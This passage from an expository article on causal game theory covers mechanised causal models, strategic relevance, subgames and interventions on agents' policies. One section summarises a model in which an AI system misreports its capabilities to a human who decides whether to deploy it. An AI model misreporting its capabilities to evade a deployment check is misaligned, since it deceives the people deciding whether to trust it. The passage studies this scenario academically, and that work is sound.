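The mechanism variables $\tilde{U}_1$ and $\tilde{U}_2$ are the players' payoff tables. Their functions in $\tilde{M}$ are constants, which always return the numbers above.

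The functions for $\tilde{D}_1$ and $\tilde{D}_2$ have to give best responses. If the second player chooses opera with probability $\tilde{D}_2$, the first player's expected payoff is $2\tilde{D}_2$ from opera and $1 - \tilde{D}_2$ from football, so opera is better when $\tilde{D}_2$ is above $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and football is better when it is below. The second player's expected payoff is $\tilde{D}_1$ from opera and $2(1 - \tilde{D}_1)$ from football, so opera is better when $\tilde{D}_1$ is above $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and football is better when it is below.

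The game has three solutions. In two of them, both players are certain to choose the same event, either opera, $(\tilde{D}_1, \tilde{D}_2) = (1, 1)$, or football, $(0, 0)$, and each choice is a best response to the other. In the third, $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, each player's probability of choosing opera is at the other's threshold. The players then meet at the opera with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$, meet at the football with the same probability, and are apart with probability $\tfrac{5}{9}$. Each gets $\tfrac{2}{3}$ on average, less than either would get by always giving way to the other.

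The mechanised SCM therefore describes three ordinary SCMs. In the first, the couple always go to the opera; in the second, they always go to the football; and in the third, they miss each other more often than not. The model does not assign probabilities to these three SCMs.

### Functions or relations

In this example, Jørgensen and colleagues require only that each policy function return some best response, and they list all three solutions. But whether the third is a solution depends on how the policy functions break ties.

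When $\tilde{D}_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, the first player expects $\tfrac{2}{3}$ from either outing, so every policy is a best response. A relation can include all of these policies, but a function has to return one number, say $t_1$. Likewise, the second player's function returns some $t_2$ when $\tilde{D}_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The point $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ satisfies both equations only if $t_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $t_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$. For example, if the first player goes to the opera whenever the choice makes no difference, then $t_1 = 1$ and only two solutions remain. Neither player has a reason of their own to pick the required number, because the first player's probability has to be $\tfrac{2}{3}$ to make the second player indifferent, and vice versa for the second player's $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

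Setting $t_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ won't work if the payoffs change. Suppose the second player comes to value an evening together at the football at 3 rather than 2. The second player is now indifferent when $\tilde{D}_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$, so the equilibrium with randomising moves to $(\tfrac{3}{4}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. The second player still chooses opera with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the first player's payoffs are the same, so a function of these two inputs alone still returns $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the equilibrium disappears from the model. To keep it, the first player's function would also need the second player's payoffs as an input. But Jørgensen and colleagues draw no arrow from $\tilde{U}_2$ to $\tilde{D}_1$, because the first player's best responses don't depend on $\tilde{U}_2$ once $\tilde{D}_2$ is fixed.

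In matching pennies, if the players can randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. If functions determine their policies, this equilibrium is a solution of the model only if both players toss a fair coin when indifferent. If either plays heads when indifferent, the model has no solution.

Ties also matter when nobody randomises. When half the workers are hard-working, Fox's list of equilibria for the job market includes many versions of the two described earlier. If nobody goes to university, the firm could treat graduates in any way, since there are none. If everybody goes, it could hire a worker without a degree with any probability up to $\tfrac{3}{5}$. There is also an equilibrium in which half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go, and the firm hires all the graduates and four fifths of the other workers.

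When everybody goes to university, the firm never meets an applicant without a degree, so any policy towards such applicants is a best response. Suppose the function that determines the firm's policy breaks every tie in favour of hiring. A worker could then skip university and still get the job, so "everybody goes" is no longer a solution. The equilibrium in which half of the hard workers go also disappears, because it requires the firm to reject some applicants without degrees while being indifferent about them. The only remaining solution is "nobody goes". If the function instead breaks ties in favour of rejection, both "nobody goes" and "everybody goes" are solutions, so a choice that doesn't affect the firm's payoff determines whether everybody can get a degree in the model.

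Hammond and colleagues use relations for this reason, and consider them essential for modelling equilibria in which agents may be indifferent. Kenton and colleagues, who have a different purpose, instead assume that each agent has a fixed order of preference among decision rules and, when several are equally good in every situation the agent might face, always adopts the first. Such an agent never switches between equally good rules for no reason, which helps an experimenter infer from a change in behaviour that the best rule has changed.

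The rational outcomes are exactly the solutions we get from all the combinations of functions that the relations allow. Any rational outcome is a solution for functions that return its policies in that context. A function describes an agent whose behaviour at ties is known, as it might be for a computer program. If we know only that the agents play best responses, a relation describes what we know, and a function adds an assumption that can remove equilibria.

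### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Jørgensen and colleagues define an independent mechanism as one whose function in $\tilde{M}$ is constant, so its value doesn't depend on the other mechanisms. The payoff tables in Battle of the Sexes are independent, as are the ice and the position of the cheese, but the players' policies and the mouse's policy are not. If every mechanism were independent, $\tilde{M}$ would have no arrows, and the model would reduce to an ordinary SCM with its parameters written out as variables, much like Dawid's graphs.

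Causal modellers usually assume that all mechanisms are independent, which lets them reuse a function from one situation in another. Hammond and colleagues point out that game-theoretic models break this assumption, because a change elsewhere in the model can give agents a reason to alter their policies.

The assumption still applies in two places. First, once the policies are fixed, intervening on one object-level variable does not change the functions for the others. Lifting the mouse into the right-hand square, for example, changes neither the ice nor the mouse's policy. Second, the functions of $\tilde{M}$ stay the same when somebody intervenes on a mechanism. The firm's price changes with demand, but the rule $\tilde{c} = 50/\tilde{b}$ does not. A modeller who uses a mechanised SCM therefore still assumes that the way agents respond to their circumstances stays fixed. If a change in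 demand also led the owners to care about market share instead of revenue, the prediction would be wrong, just as the original SCM's was.

The mechanism of a variable that no agent controls can also depend on other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give an example from recommender systems, which might push users towards extreme views to make their clicks easier to predict. One proposal to address this worry is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward in the object-level graph. But developers commonly build such a user model from past clicks. If people start to react differently to recommendations, the data change, and so does the function that predicts clicks. The mechanism of the user's later opinions therefore has an arrow to the mechanism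 of the reward, which has an arrow to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that the system may therefore adapt to how its recommendations change people, which the object-level graph alone would not show. Hammond and colleagues' version could not include the first arrow, because it allows arrows only into decision rules.

### Utility as a variable or a function

In an influence diagram, an agent's utility is a variable with its own node. Jørgensen and colleagues instead define utility outside the causal graph, as a function $U: \mathrm{ran}(\mathbf{V}) \to \mathbb{R}$ that assigns a number to each possible outcome in $\mathrm{ran}(\mathbf{V})$.

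In one example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. With utility nodes, the graph would have a variable $N$ for the number of bicycles, with arrows from it to $U_1 = N$ and $U_2 = -N$. In a causal model one can intervene on any variable separately, so it should be possible to set $U_1$ to 1,000 while $N$ and $U_2$ stay as they were. This makes no sense if $U_1$ simply is the number of bicycles, because the two utilities are then related by logic rather than by separate causal mechanisms.

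The objection does not apply when a payoff is a real event. A firm's revenue, for example, is money in a bank account, which somebody could seize without changing prices or sales. The mouse's utility in the original example records whether it got the cheese, which is also an event. In such cases, one can keep the event as an ordinary variable and let the utility function return its value. Jørgensen and colleagues do this in Battle of the Sexes, where the payoffs are nodes and each player's utility equals their own payoff.

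Utility nodes let us model a change in what an agent wants as an ordinary intervention. When utility is a function outside the graph, the model has no variable to change. Jørgensen and colleagues face this problem in a later example, where taxes or advocacy shift voters' preferences, and they add an explicit utility node. The nodes also make it easy to see which variables an agent cares about. I think the function is the better definition and the node is often the more convenient notation, provided that nobody interprets an intervention on it as changing only the agent's satisfaction.

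### What the agents know

A best response depends on the actual values of the other mechanisms. The firm charges $50/b$ for the true $b$, and the mouse responds to the true position of the cheese. Hammond and colleagues state that this assumes all the agents know the parameters of the game. They describe this as a common prior assumption, meaning that everybody starts from the same probabilities. They also say that the assumption can be relaxed, but that this adds complexity, and Fox repeats the point.

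*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption for multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). In its example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. Both the human and the system know whether they are high or low. The system reports its capabilities, truthfully or not, and gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying it. In one equilibrium, the system reports truthfully and the human deploys it only if the report is true.

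But the system has misunderstood the test. It believes that the human cannot see its capabilities, and that the human wants to deploy it only if they are low. The game it believes it is playing has an equilibrium in which it always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it whenever it does so. Under this policy, the system reports falsely in the 10% of cases where its capabilities are high. The human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy the system. The resulting pair of policies is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the imagined one.

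To describe such situations, Foxabbott and colleagues define a subjective MAID as a game together with each agent's beliefs about which subjective MAID is the true one. Because subjective MAIDs themselves contain beliefs, the definition covers what one agent thinks another thinks, to any depth. The example needs only two subjective MAIDs, one real and one imagined. In the real MAID, the human is certain that the real MAID is the true one, while the system is certain that the imagined MAID is. In the imagined MAID, both are certain that it is the true one. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the true model.

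No common prior could produce these beliefs. The system is certain of the imagined game in both cases, so a common prior would have to assign the real game probability zero, and the human could then never come to believe in it.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists if the game is finite and the agents remember everything they have known and done. However, an equilibrium can now include odd behaviour, because the human's policy must also specify what the human would do in the imagined game. Since the human is certain that this game isn't real, any behaviour in it is a best response, including deploying the system at random. The system, which believes the imagined game is real, would then have to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational.

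An alternative is to assume that chains of beliefs about beliefs end, and to compute best responses from the innermost belief outwards. Suppose the system believes that the human expects truthful reports. In the imagined game, the human would therefore deploy the system exactly when it reports low capabilities, so the system's best response is to always report low capabilities. The real human can follow this reasoning, expects that report, and deploys the system only if the report is true. At each step, an agent best responds to policies fixed in earlier steps, so there are no cyclic equations to solve.

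In a mechanised SCM without common knowledge, the firm's price would depend on its belief about $b$ rather than on $b$ itself. A firm that still believed $b = 1$ would charge 50 after the change. The modeller would need to know what each agent believes and, in a game, also what each agent believes about the others. Foxabbott and colleagues do not use a single graph to represent the whole structure of beliefs, so their framework has no equivalent of the diagram in which an arrow from $\tilde{b}$ to $\tilde{c}$ shows that the firm will adapt.

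## Which mechanisms a policy responds to

In the pricing example, we found the arrow from $\tilde{b}$ to $\tilde{c}$ by solving the firm's problem. In a larger model, solving every agent's problem to find out which mechanisms matter to each agent would take a lot of work. Much of this work is unnecessary, because the object-level graph rules out many of the possible arrows before any payoffs or probabilities are specified.

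### The job market in full

The job market is small enough to check every arrow. As before, the worker knows their own temperament ($T$) and chooses education ($E$), while the firm sees only education when it decides on an offer ($J$). Hammond and colleagues give these payoffs for each combination, with the worker's first:

| | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working, university** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
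| **Hard-working, no university** | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **Lazy, university** | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **Lazy, no university** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If $U_W$ is the worker's payoff and $U_F$ the firm's, the arrows are

$$T \to E \to J, \qquad T, E, J \to U_W, \qquad T, J \to U_F$$

The five mechanism variables are the share of hard workers $\tilde{T}$, the worker's rule $\tilde{E}$, the hiring rule $\tilde{J}$, and the two payoff tables $\tilde{U}_W$ and $\tilde{U}_F$. Each agent's rule could depend on any of the other four mechanisms, so there are eight possible arrows.

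### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch first studied this question for decision rules alone. In their example, Alice wants a view of the ocean and considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule, because the poison is less likely to kill the tree if he calls a doctor at the first sign of sickness. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he cares whether the tree will die, and once he knows that it is sick, whether she poisoned it doesn't affect its chance of dying.

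In their definition, a decision $D$ strategically relies on another decision $D'$ if there are two policy profiles that differ only in the rule for $D'$, and some rule for $D$ is optimal under one profile but not under the other. Hammond and colleagues extend this to all mechanisms and to any rationality relation. A mechanism $\tilde{V}$ is relevant to a decision rule $\tilde{D}$ if

$$R_D(\tilde{c}) \neq R_D(\tilde{c}')$$

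for some contexts $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{c}'$ that differ only in $\tilde{V}$. In other words, changing this one mechanism can change the set of rules that the agent might adopt. For an agent that chooses at random whatever the circumstances, this set never changes, so no mechanism is relevant.

### The graphical test

To apply the test, we take the object-level graph and give each variable its mechanism as an extra parent, without any arrows between the mechanisms. Let $U_D$ be the agent's payoffs that are downstream of $D$. If there are none, the decision cannot affect the agent's utility, and no mechanism is relevant to it. Otherwise, Hammond and colleagues prove that under best response $\tilde{V}$ is relevant to $\tilde{D}$ if and only if

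$$\tilde{V} \not\perp U_D \mid D, \mathrm{Pa}_D \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{V} \not\perp \mathrm{Pa}_D$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not d-separated from". The first condition means that the mechanism can affect the payoff the agent should expect, even after the agent has made its observations and chosen an action. The second means that the mechanism can affect what the agent observes in the first place.

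The worker observes $T$ and chooses $E$. The hiring rule is relevant to this choice because the worker doesn't know $J$ when choosing, so the path $\tilde{J} \to J \to U_W$ is open. The worker's own payoff table is relevant because it directly affects $U_W$.

The firm's payoff table is not relevant to the worker. Every path from $\tilde{U}_F$ passes through $U_F$, a collider that the worker has not observed, so neither condition holds. A worker who already knew the hiring rule would not need to know if the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker fell from 2 to 1. A missing arrow rules out only direct dependence, so the change could still affect the worker by leading the firm to adopt a different hiring rule.

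The share of hard workers meets only one of the test's two conditions. The worker observes $T$, and knowing $T$ blocks every route from $\tilde{T}$ to $U_W$, so the first condition fails. The second condition holds because $\tilde{T}$ directly affects $T$, which is the worker's observation.

The firm observes $E$ and chooses $J$. Its own payoff table is relevant and the worker's is not, for the same reasons as before. Because the firm cannot observe temperament, the share of hard workers is also relevant, through the path $\tilde{T} \to T \to U_F$.

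It may seem that the firm doesn't need the worker's rule, because it sees what the worker did. However, education is a collider on the route

$$\tilde{E} \to E \leftarrow T \to U_F$$

so observing it opens the route. A degree is evidence of temperament, and the strength of that evidence depends on who goes to university. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know the first player's betting rule to judge what the bet reveals about the card.

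Six of the eight possible arrows therefore remain. Two of them run between the worker's rule and the hiring rule, one in each direction, and form the cycle that allows the game to have several equilibria.

A missing arrow rules out a dependence for all payoffs and probabilities on this graph, while an arrow means only that the dependence exists for some of them. For example, if a job were worth nothing to the worker, the hiring rule would not affect the worker's choice, although the graph could stay the same. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to find out whether an agent in a particular system actually adapts.

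### Situations that never arise

The arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule is there because the share affects which rules are best responses, even though the worker already knows their own temperament. Suppose the firm hires only graduates. A hard worker then gets 4 by going to university and 0 by not going, while a lazy worker gets 3 by going and 0 by not going. If both kinds of worker exist, the only best response is to go regardless of temperament. If everybody is hard-working, the rule "go if hard-working, stay away if lazy" is also a best response, because its second half never applies.

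The set is the same for every share strictly between 0 and 1. The arrow exists only because best response does not restrict what the worker would do in a situation with probability zero.

Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires a best response in every part of the game that can be treated as a game of its own, even parts that play never reaches. Here, a lazy worker would have to choose university whether or not lazy workers exist, so the share no longer matters and the arrow disappears. Hammond and colleagues show that Koller and Milch's strategic relevance corresponds to this notion, and that its test consists of the first condition alone. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses this narrower test to draw its mechanised graphs, so the arrows for the same game may differ between papers.

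For other kinds of agent, the share of lazy workers can matter in ordinary cases too. For example, a worker might accept any rule whose expected payoff is within 1 of the best. If the firm still hires only graduates and a quarter of workers are lazy, a rule that keeps only the lazy ones away from university has an expected payoff $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 = 0.75$ below the best, so it is acceptable. If half are lazy, the gap is 1.5, which is too large.

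### Why the test works

The proof starts by listing the probabilities that determine the agent's choice. If the agent uses a candidate rule $\hat{\pi}$, the expected value of a payoff $U$ is

$$\sum_{u,\, d,\, \mathrm{pa}_D} u \cdot \Pr(u \mid d, \mathrm{pa}_D)\; \hat{\pi}(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\; \Pr(\mathrm{pa}_D)$$

The first probability describes what follows from each action after each observation, and the last describes how often each observation occurs. Neither depends on $\hat{\pi}$. The agent needs only these two probabilities to compare its rules, so a mechanism that cannot change either of them is irrelevant to that comparison.

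The remaining step is to find the mechanisms that can change these probabilities. Research on Bayesian networks, which represent probability distributions by graphs, had already solved this problem by adding an extra parent to the variable in question and checking whether that parent is d-separated from the variables in the probability. Applying this method to $\Pr(u \mid d, \mathrm{pa}_D)$ gives the first condition of the test, and applying it to $\Pr(\mathrm{pa}_D)$ gives the second.

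Under subgame perfection, the agent must choose optimally after each observation separately. The probability of the observation, $\Pr(\mathrm{pa}_D)$, then makes no difference, so one can remove it from the list, along with the second condition. For a different rationality relation, one lists the probabilities that determine that relation and checks them in the same way.

To show that the second condition is not too broad, Hammond and colleagues construct a model for each graph that satisfies it. The mechanism affects an observation $Z$ through a chain of variables that each copy the one before. A similar chain connects the agent's action to its payoff, which is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. If the mechanism makes $Z$ always equal 1, a rule that chooses action 0 when $Z = 0$ can still be a best response. If the mechanism sometimes makes $Z$ equal 0, that rule is not a best response.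 The lazy worker in a world of hard workers is an example of this construction.

### Solving part of a game

Once we know which rules depend on which mechanisms, we may be able to solve part of a game, called a subgame, without considering the rest. A set of variables can form a subgame if it includes every variable whose mechanism is relevant to one of its decisions and every variable on a directed path between two of its members. We then fix the variables outside the set at particular values and solve the subgame.

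The original job market has no smaller subgame of this kind under best response, since each agent's rule depends on the other's. Hammond and colleagues consider a variation in which the firm cares whether the worker has studied, but not about the worker's temperament. This removes the arrow $T \to U_F$, so the worker's rule is no longer relevant to the firm. Using the test for subgame perfection, they find three smaller sets of variables that can form subgames. The smallest contains only the firm's decision and payoff, and gives one subgame for workers with a degree and another for workers without one.

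Suppose that in this variation the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anybody else, and gets 0 from a rejection. Solving the two subgames shows that the firm should hire graduates and reject everybody else, so every worker should go to university. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the firm rejects everybody and nobody goes to university. Subgame perfection rules it out because it depends on a threat to reject graduates, which the firm would not want to carry out if a graduate applied.

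A game tree for the same situation has no proper subgames. The firm cannot see temperament, so it doesn't know whether it is in the branch for hard workers or the branch for lazy ones, and neither branch is a subgame. The tree does not show that temperament is irrelevant to the firm's decision.

Solving subgames separately can greatly reduce computation. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, one player wins if everybody chooses heads, while all the others play matching pennies in pairs. The game tree again has no proper subgames, but in the graph each pair forms a subgame. With 50 pairs, we can solve 50 two-player games and then find the remaining player's best response, instead of solving one 101-player game.

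Decision rules that depend on each other in a cycle have to be solved together. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this to methods that train several agents jointly and then let them act separately.

A similar test can simplify a game by removing observations. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, show that an agent can ignore an observation if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from the payoffs that the decision affects. They return to the landowners along a new road, but now each owner sees everything built further north before choosing between a factory, a shopping mall and houses. An owner in the tenth row could face more than a billion ($3^{19}$) combinations of observations. Their algorithm starts with no observations and adds back the useful ones, which leaves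 at most 27 combinations for each owner.

Every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, but the reduction may remove some of the original's equilibria. These can include equilibria in which agents coordinate by all reacting to the same irrelevant fact. Milch and Koller found games in which a lost equilibrium of this kind was the best for every agent.

### Agents who forget

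Relevance can also hold between two decisions of the same agent. This affects whether an equilibrium exists when agents use behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision.

Hammond and colleagues use a game to show that an equilibrium in behavioural policies may not exist. In a version of that game, a player sets two switches but has forgotten the first setting by the time they choose the second. An opponent guesses whether both are up or both are down. If the switches differ, the player loses 2 and the opponent gets nothing. If they match, the player wins 1 when the guess is wrong and loses 1 when it is right, and the opponent gets the reverse.

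If the opponent always makes the same guess, the player will set both switches the other way, and the opponent will then want to change the guess. In an equilibrium, the opponent would therefore have to randomise, which requires "both up" and "both down" to be equally likely. If the player puts the first switch up with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, this means

$$pq = (1-p)(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad p + q = 1$$

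The switches then differ with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least one half, and the player loses at least 1 on average. But at least one of the two matching settings would give the player 0 or more, so this isn't an equilibrium either. The player could avoid the problem by tossing one coin in advance to choose between "both up" and "both down", but a behavioural policy does not allow this.

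In the graph, the rule for each switch is relevant to the rule for the other. An agent has sufficient recall if the strategic relevance arrows among its own decision rules form no cycle. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Cycles between different agents' rules don't affect sufficient recall, so every agent has it in the job market game and in any game where each agent makes one decision.

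Sufficient recall is a weaker requirement than perfect recall, which requires an agent to remember everything it has known and done. Suppose someone reads a report, makes a choice, and later makes a second choice, remembering the first choice but not the report. If the payoff depends only on the two choices, the rule for the first choice is not relevant to the rule for the second, so the agent has sufficient recall despite forgetting the report. If the payoff also depends on the report's contents, the first choice is useful evidence about those contents. Each rule is then relevant to the other, and the agent does not have sufficient recall.

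The condition guarantees an equilibrium, but one can exist without it. For example, the agent described earlier, who wins a prize if two switches are both up, has an equilibrium in which it sets both up, even if it forgets how it set the first before setting the second.

Under best response, that agent could also leave both switches down, even if it remembers the first switch. Subgame perfection rules this out because the agent must raise the second switch after raising the first, so it should raise the first. Hammond and colleagues prove that, with sufficient recall, a rationality relation that requires a best response in every subgame gives exactly the subgame perfect equilibria, and that at least one always exists.

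## Interventions before and after the agents choose

An arrow from a mechanism into a policy shows that the agent has reason to adapt when that mechanism changes. The agent can adapt only if it knows about the change, and the graph does not record which agents know. The modeller supplies this information by choosing where in the model to make the change.

Suppose demand in the pricing example changes without the firm's knowledge. We model this by leaving the mechanism $\tilde{b}$ at 1 and replacing the function for sales with $100 - 0.5P$, so the price stays at 50. If the firm knows about the change, we instead set $\tilde{b}$ to 0.5, and the price rises to 100.

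Kenton and colleagues call the change to the sales function a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the firm has chosen a policy. They call the change to $\tilde{b}$ a pre-policy intervention. To compute the effect of a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then alters the result, whereas for a pre-policy intervention one alters the game before solving it.

Hammond and colleagues point out that, despite their names, pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know when they decide, not in when the intervention happens. If customers became less sensitive to price a year ago and the firm still hasn't noticed, the change is post-policy.

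In Dawid's graphs, where no mechanism depends on another, setting a parameter node has the same effect as a soft intervention on its variable. Hammond and colleagues remark that the two are still essentially equivalent for a single agent with sufficient recall. This is true of a change to the agent's only decision, since no other policy could respond, but not of a change to the environment. The firm is a single agent with a single decision, yet it charges 50 under one type of intervention and 100 under the other.

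### The equilibria of the job market

With several agents, we first need to know which policies they might have. Suppose again that half the workers are hard-working. Let $g$ be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and $n$ the probability that it hires somebody without a degree.

A hard worker expects $5g - 1$ from going to university and $5n$ from staying away, so going is better if $g - n$ is above $\tfrac{1}{5}$. A lazy worker expects $5g - 2$ from going, so their threshold is $\tfrac{2}{5}$. The firm wants to hire an applicant if the probability that they are hard-working is above $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and is indifferent at exactly $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

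- **Below $\tfrac{1}{5}$.** Nobody goes to university. Half the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so the firm hires them all and $n = 1$. Any $g$ will do, because $g - n$ cannot then be above zero.
- **Exactly $\tfrac{1}{5}$.** Lazy workers stay away and hard workers are indifferent. If no hard worker went, $n$ would be 1 and $g$ would have to be $\tfrac{6}{5}$, which is impossible. So some go, every graduate is hard-working, $g = 1$ and $n = \tfrac{4}{5}$. The firm must be indifferent about the other applicants, a third of whom must therefore be hard-working. This happens when half of the hard workers go.
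- **Between $\tfrac{1}{5}$ and $\tfrac{2}{5}$.** Only hard workers go, so the firm hires every graduate and nobody else. But then $g - n = 1$, a contradiction.
- **$\tfrac{2}{5}$ or more.** All hard workers go. If any lazy workers stayed away, which they would do only at exactly $\tfrac{2}{5}$, the firm would again hire every graduate and nobody else, a contradiction. So everybody goes, $g = 1$, and $n$ is at most $\tfrac{3}{5}$.

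| Who goes to university | $g$ | $n$ | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Half of the hard workers** | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| **Everybody** | 1 | 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

The firm's average payoff is 0.5 in all of them.

### Seeing a graduate and making one

Suppose we observe that a worker went to university and want to predict their payoff. The observation rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes. If half of the hard workers go, the worker must be hard-working and gets 4. If everybody goes, we learn nothing about the worker's temperament, and the average payoff is $\tfrac{7}{2}$. The prediction is therefore 4 or $\tfrac{7}{2}$.

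We can also observe a mechanism. If we learn that workers go to university whatever their temperament, we keep only the equilibria in which everyone goes, and the prediction is $\tfrac{7}{2}$.

Now suppose that somebody forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know. This is the post-policy intervention $do(E = \text{university})$. It breaks the link between temperament and education, so the worker is lazy half the time and studying costs $\tfrac{3}{2}$ on average. The firm treats the worker like any other graduate, so the worker's expected payoff is

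$$5g - \tfrac{3}{2}$$

In the equilibria where some or all workers would have gone anyway, $g = 1$ and the payoff is $\tfrac{7}{2}$. Where nobody would have gone, $g$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the full set of possible payoffs is the interval $[-\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{7}{2}]$. Hammond and colleagues give only the endpoints, $\{-\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{7}{2}\}$, and Fox repeats their answer. It would be complete if the firm could not randomise, but Hammond and colleagues' own list of equilibria allows every probability.

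The interval is wide because best response doesn't limit how the firm would treat a graduate when it expects none, and the intervention produces one. This can happen with any secret change that puts agents in circumstances they had no reason to prepare for.

For a pre-policy intervention, Hammond and colleagues consider a public lottery that sends each worker to university with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever their temperament. We set the worker's decision rule to this lottery and let the firm respond. A degree is no longer evidence of anything, since half of the graduates and half of the others are hard-working, so the firm hires everybody. The worker's average payoff is

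$$5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{2} = \tfrac{17}{4}$$

Observing such a rule is different from imposing it. No equilibrium of the original game contains this rule, so conditioning on observing it leaves no equilibria on which to base a prediction.

We can also make the lottery secret and compulsory university public, which shows how much the firm's knowledge matters for the same change:

| | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
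|---|---|---|
| **Everybody has to go** | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| **Lottery for half the workers** | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

In this game, the worker is never worse off when the firm knows how graduates were selected. That knowledge gives the firm a reason to hire graduates, whom it might otherwise reject.

### Answers that are sets

In an ordinary SCM, an intervention gives one distribution. In a game, it gives one distribution for each rational outcome. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to an interventional query as the set

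$$\Pr{}^{\mathcal{R}}(x_{\mathcal{I}}) = \{\Pr{}^{\pi}(x_{\mathcal{I}}) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})\}$$

$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})$ contains the rational outcomes of the game after the intervention $\mathcal{I}$. If the intervention is entirely post-policy, these are the same as the rational outcomes of the original game. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly obtain a set by replacing the functions of the chosen mechanism variables with constants and finding every solution of the remaining equations.

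A decision-maker may want less than the whole set. One option is to report its smallest and largest members, as in the table. Another is to ask whether a statement holds in every equilibrium, or in at least one. For example, secretly forcing the worker to go to university doesn't raise the worker's average payoff in any equilibrium. It lowers the payoff in some equilibria and makes no difference in those where everybody was going anyway.

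A secret change doesn't change the agents' policies, so we could compare payoffs within each equilibrium. After a public change, there may be no natural way to match new equilibria with old ones. Whether the lottery helps workers depends on which equilibrium they start from. It gives them $\tfrac{17}{4}$, which is $\tfrac{3}{4}$ less than they had if nobody was going to university, $\tfrac{1}{4}$ more if half of the hard workers were going, and $\tfrac{3}{4}$ more if everybody was.

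Hammond and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over policies, which would give a single expected value. With equal weight on the three starting payoffs, the lottery would produce an average gain of about 0.08. But nothing in the payoffs justifies equal weights, and slightly different weights would turn the gain into a loss. Without evidence about how the market behaves, I would rather report the three differences.

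The set of equilibria can also be empty, as in matching pennies when the players cannot randomise. Any claim that something holds in all equilibria is then trivially true, so one should check that an equilibrium exists before relying on such a claim.

Computing the set can be difficult. Fox shows that finding even one Nash equilibrium of a multi-agent influence diagram is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. If we already know the policies, for instance from records of whom the firm has hired, we can answer a post-policy query without computing the set. We put the policies into the model and calculate the effect as in any SCM, without assuming that anybody is rational. For a pre-policy query, we need a rationality relation to work out how the agents will respond, because their past behaviour is not enough to tell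 us.

### Changes that only some agents know about

In the cases so far, either every agent who could adapt knew about a change or none did. Often, only some know. In Fox's supply chain example, the effect of a disruption at one company depends on which other companies have heard about it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) specifies separately for each agent which interventions are visible, meaning that the agent has an opportunity to adapt to them. If all interventions are visible to an agent, they are all pre-policy for that agent, and if none are, they are all post-policy.

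For example, suppose that nobody goes to university, the firm hires everybody, and the share of hard workers then falls from a half to a quarter. The payoffs depend on who finds out:

| Who knows | Worker's average payoff | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody, or only the workers** | 5 | −0.75 |
| **Only the firm** | 0 | −0.25 |
| **Everybody** | 0 or 0.25 | −0.25 |

If only the workers know, they have no reason to change their behaviour, since the firm is still hiring everybody. If only the firm knows, it rejects everybody without a degree, and the workers don't get degrees because they still expect to be hired. If everybody knows, there are two equilibria. In one, nobody goes to university and nobody gets a job. In the other, all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go, and the firm hires two fifths of the graduates and nobody else.

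To calculate such results, Mishra and colleagues apply the changes that one agent can see, solve the resulting game, and fix that agent's policy. They then do the same for each remaining agent in turn, keeping the earlier policies fixed and first undoing any changes that the agent doesn't know about. They prove that such a sequence exists for any set of interventions, whichever of them each agent can see. The final outcome depends on all the changes, including any that no agent knows about, so computing it requires all of them to be in place.

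The algorithm picks one rational outcome at random at each stage, so each run gives only one of the possible answers. Finding them all requires following every possible choice at every stage.

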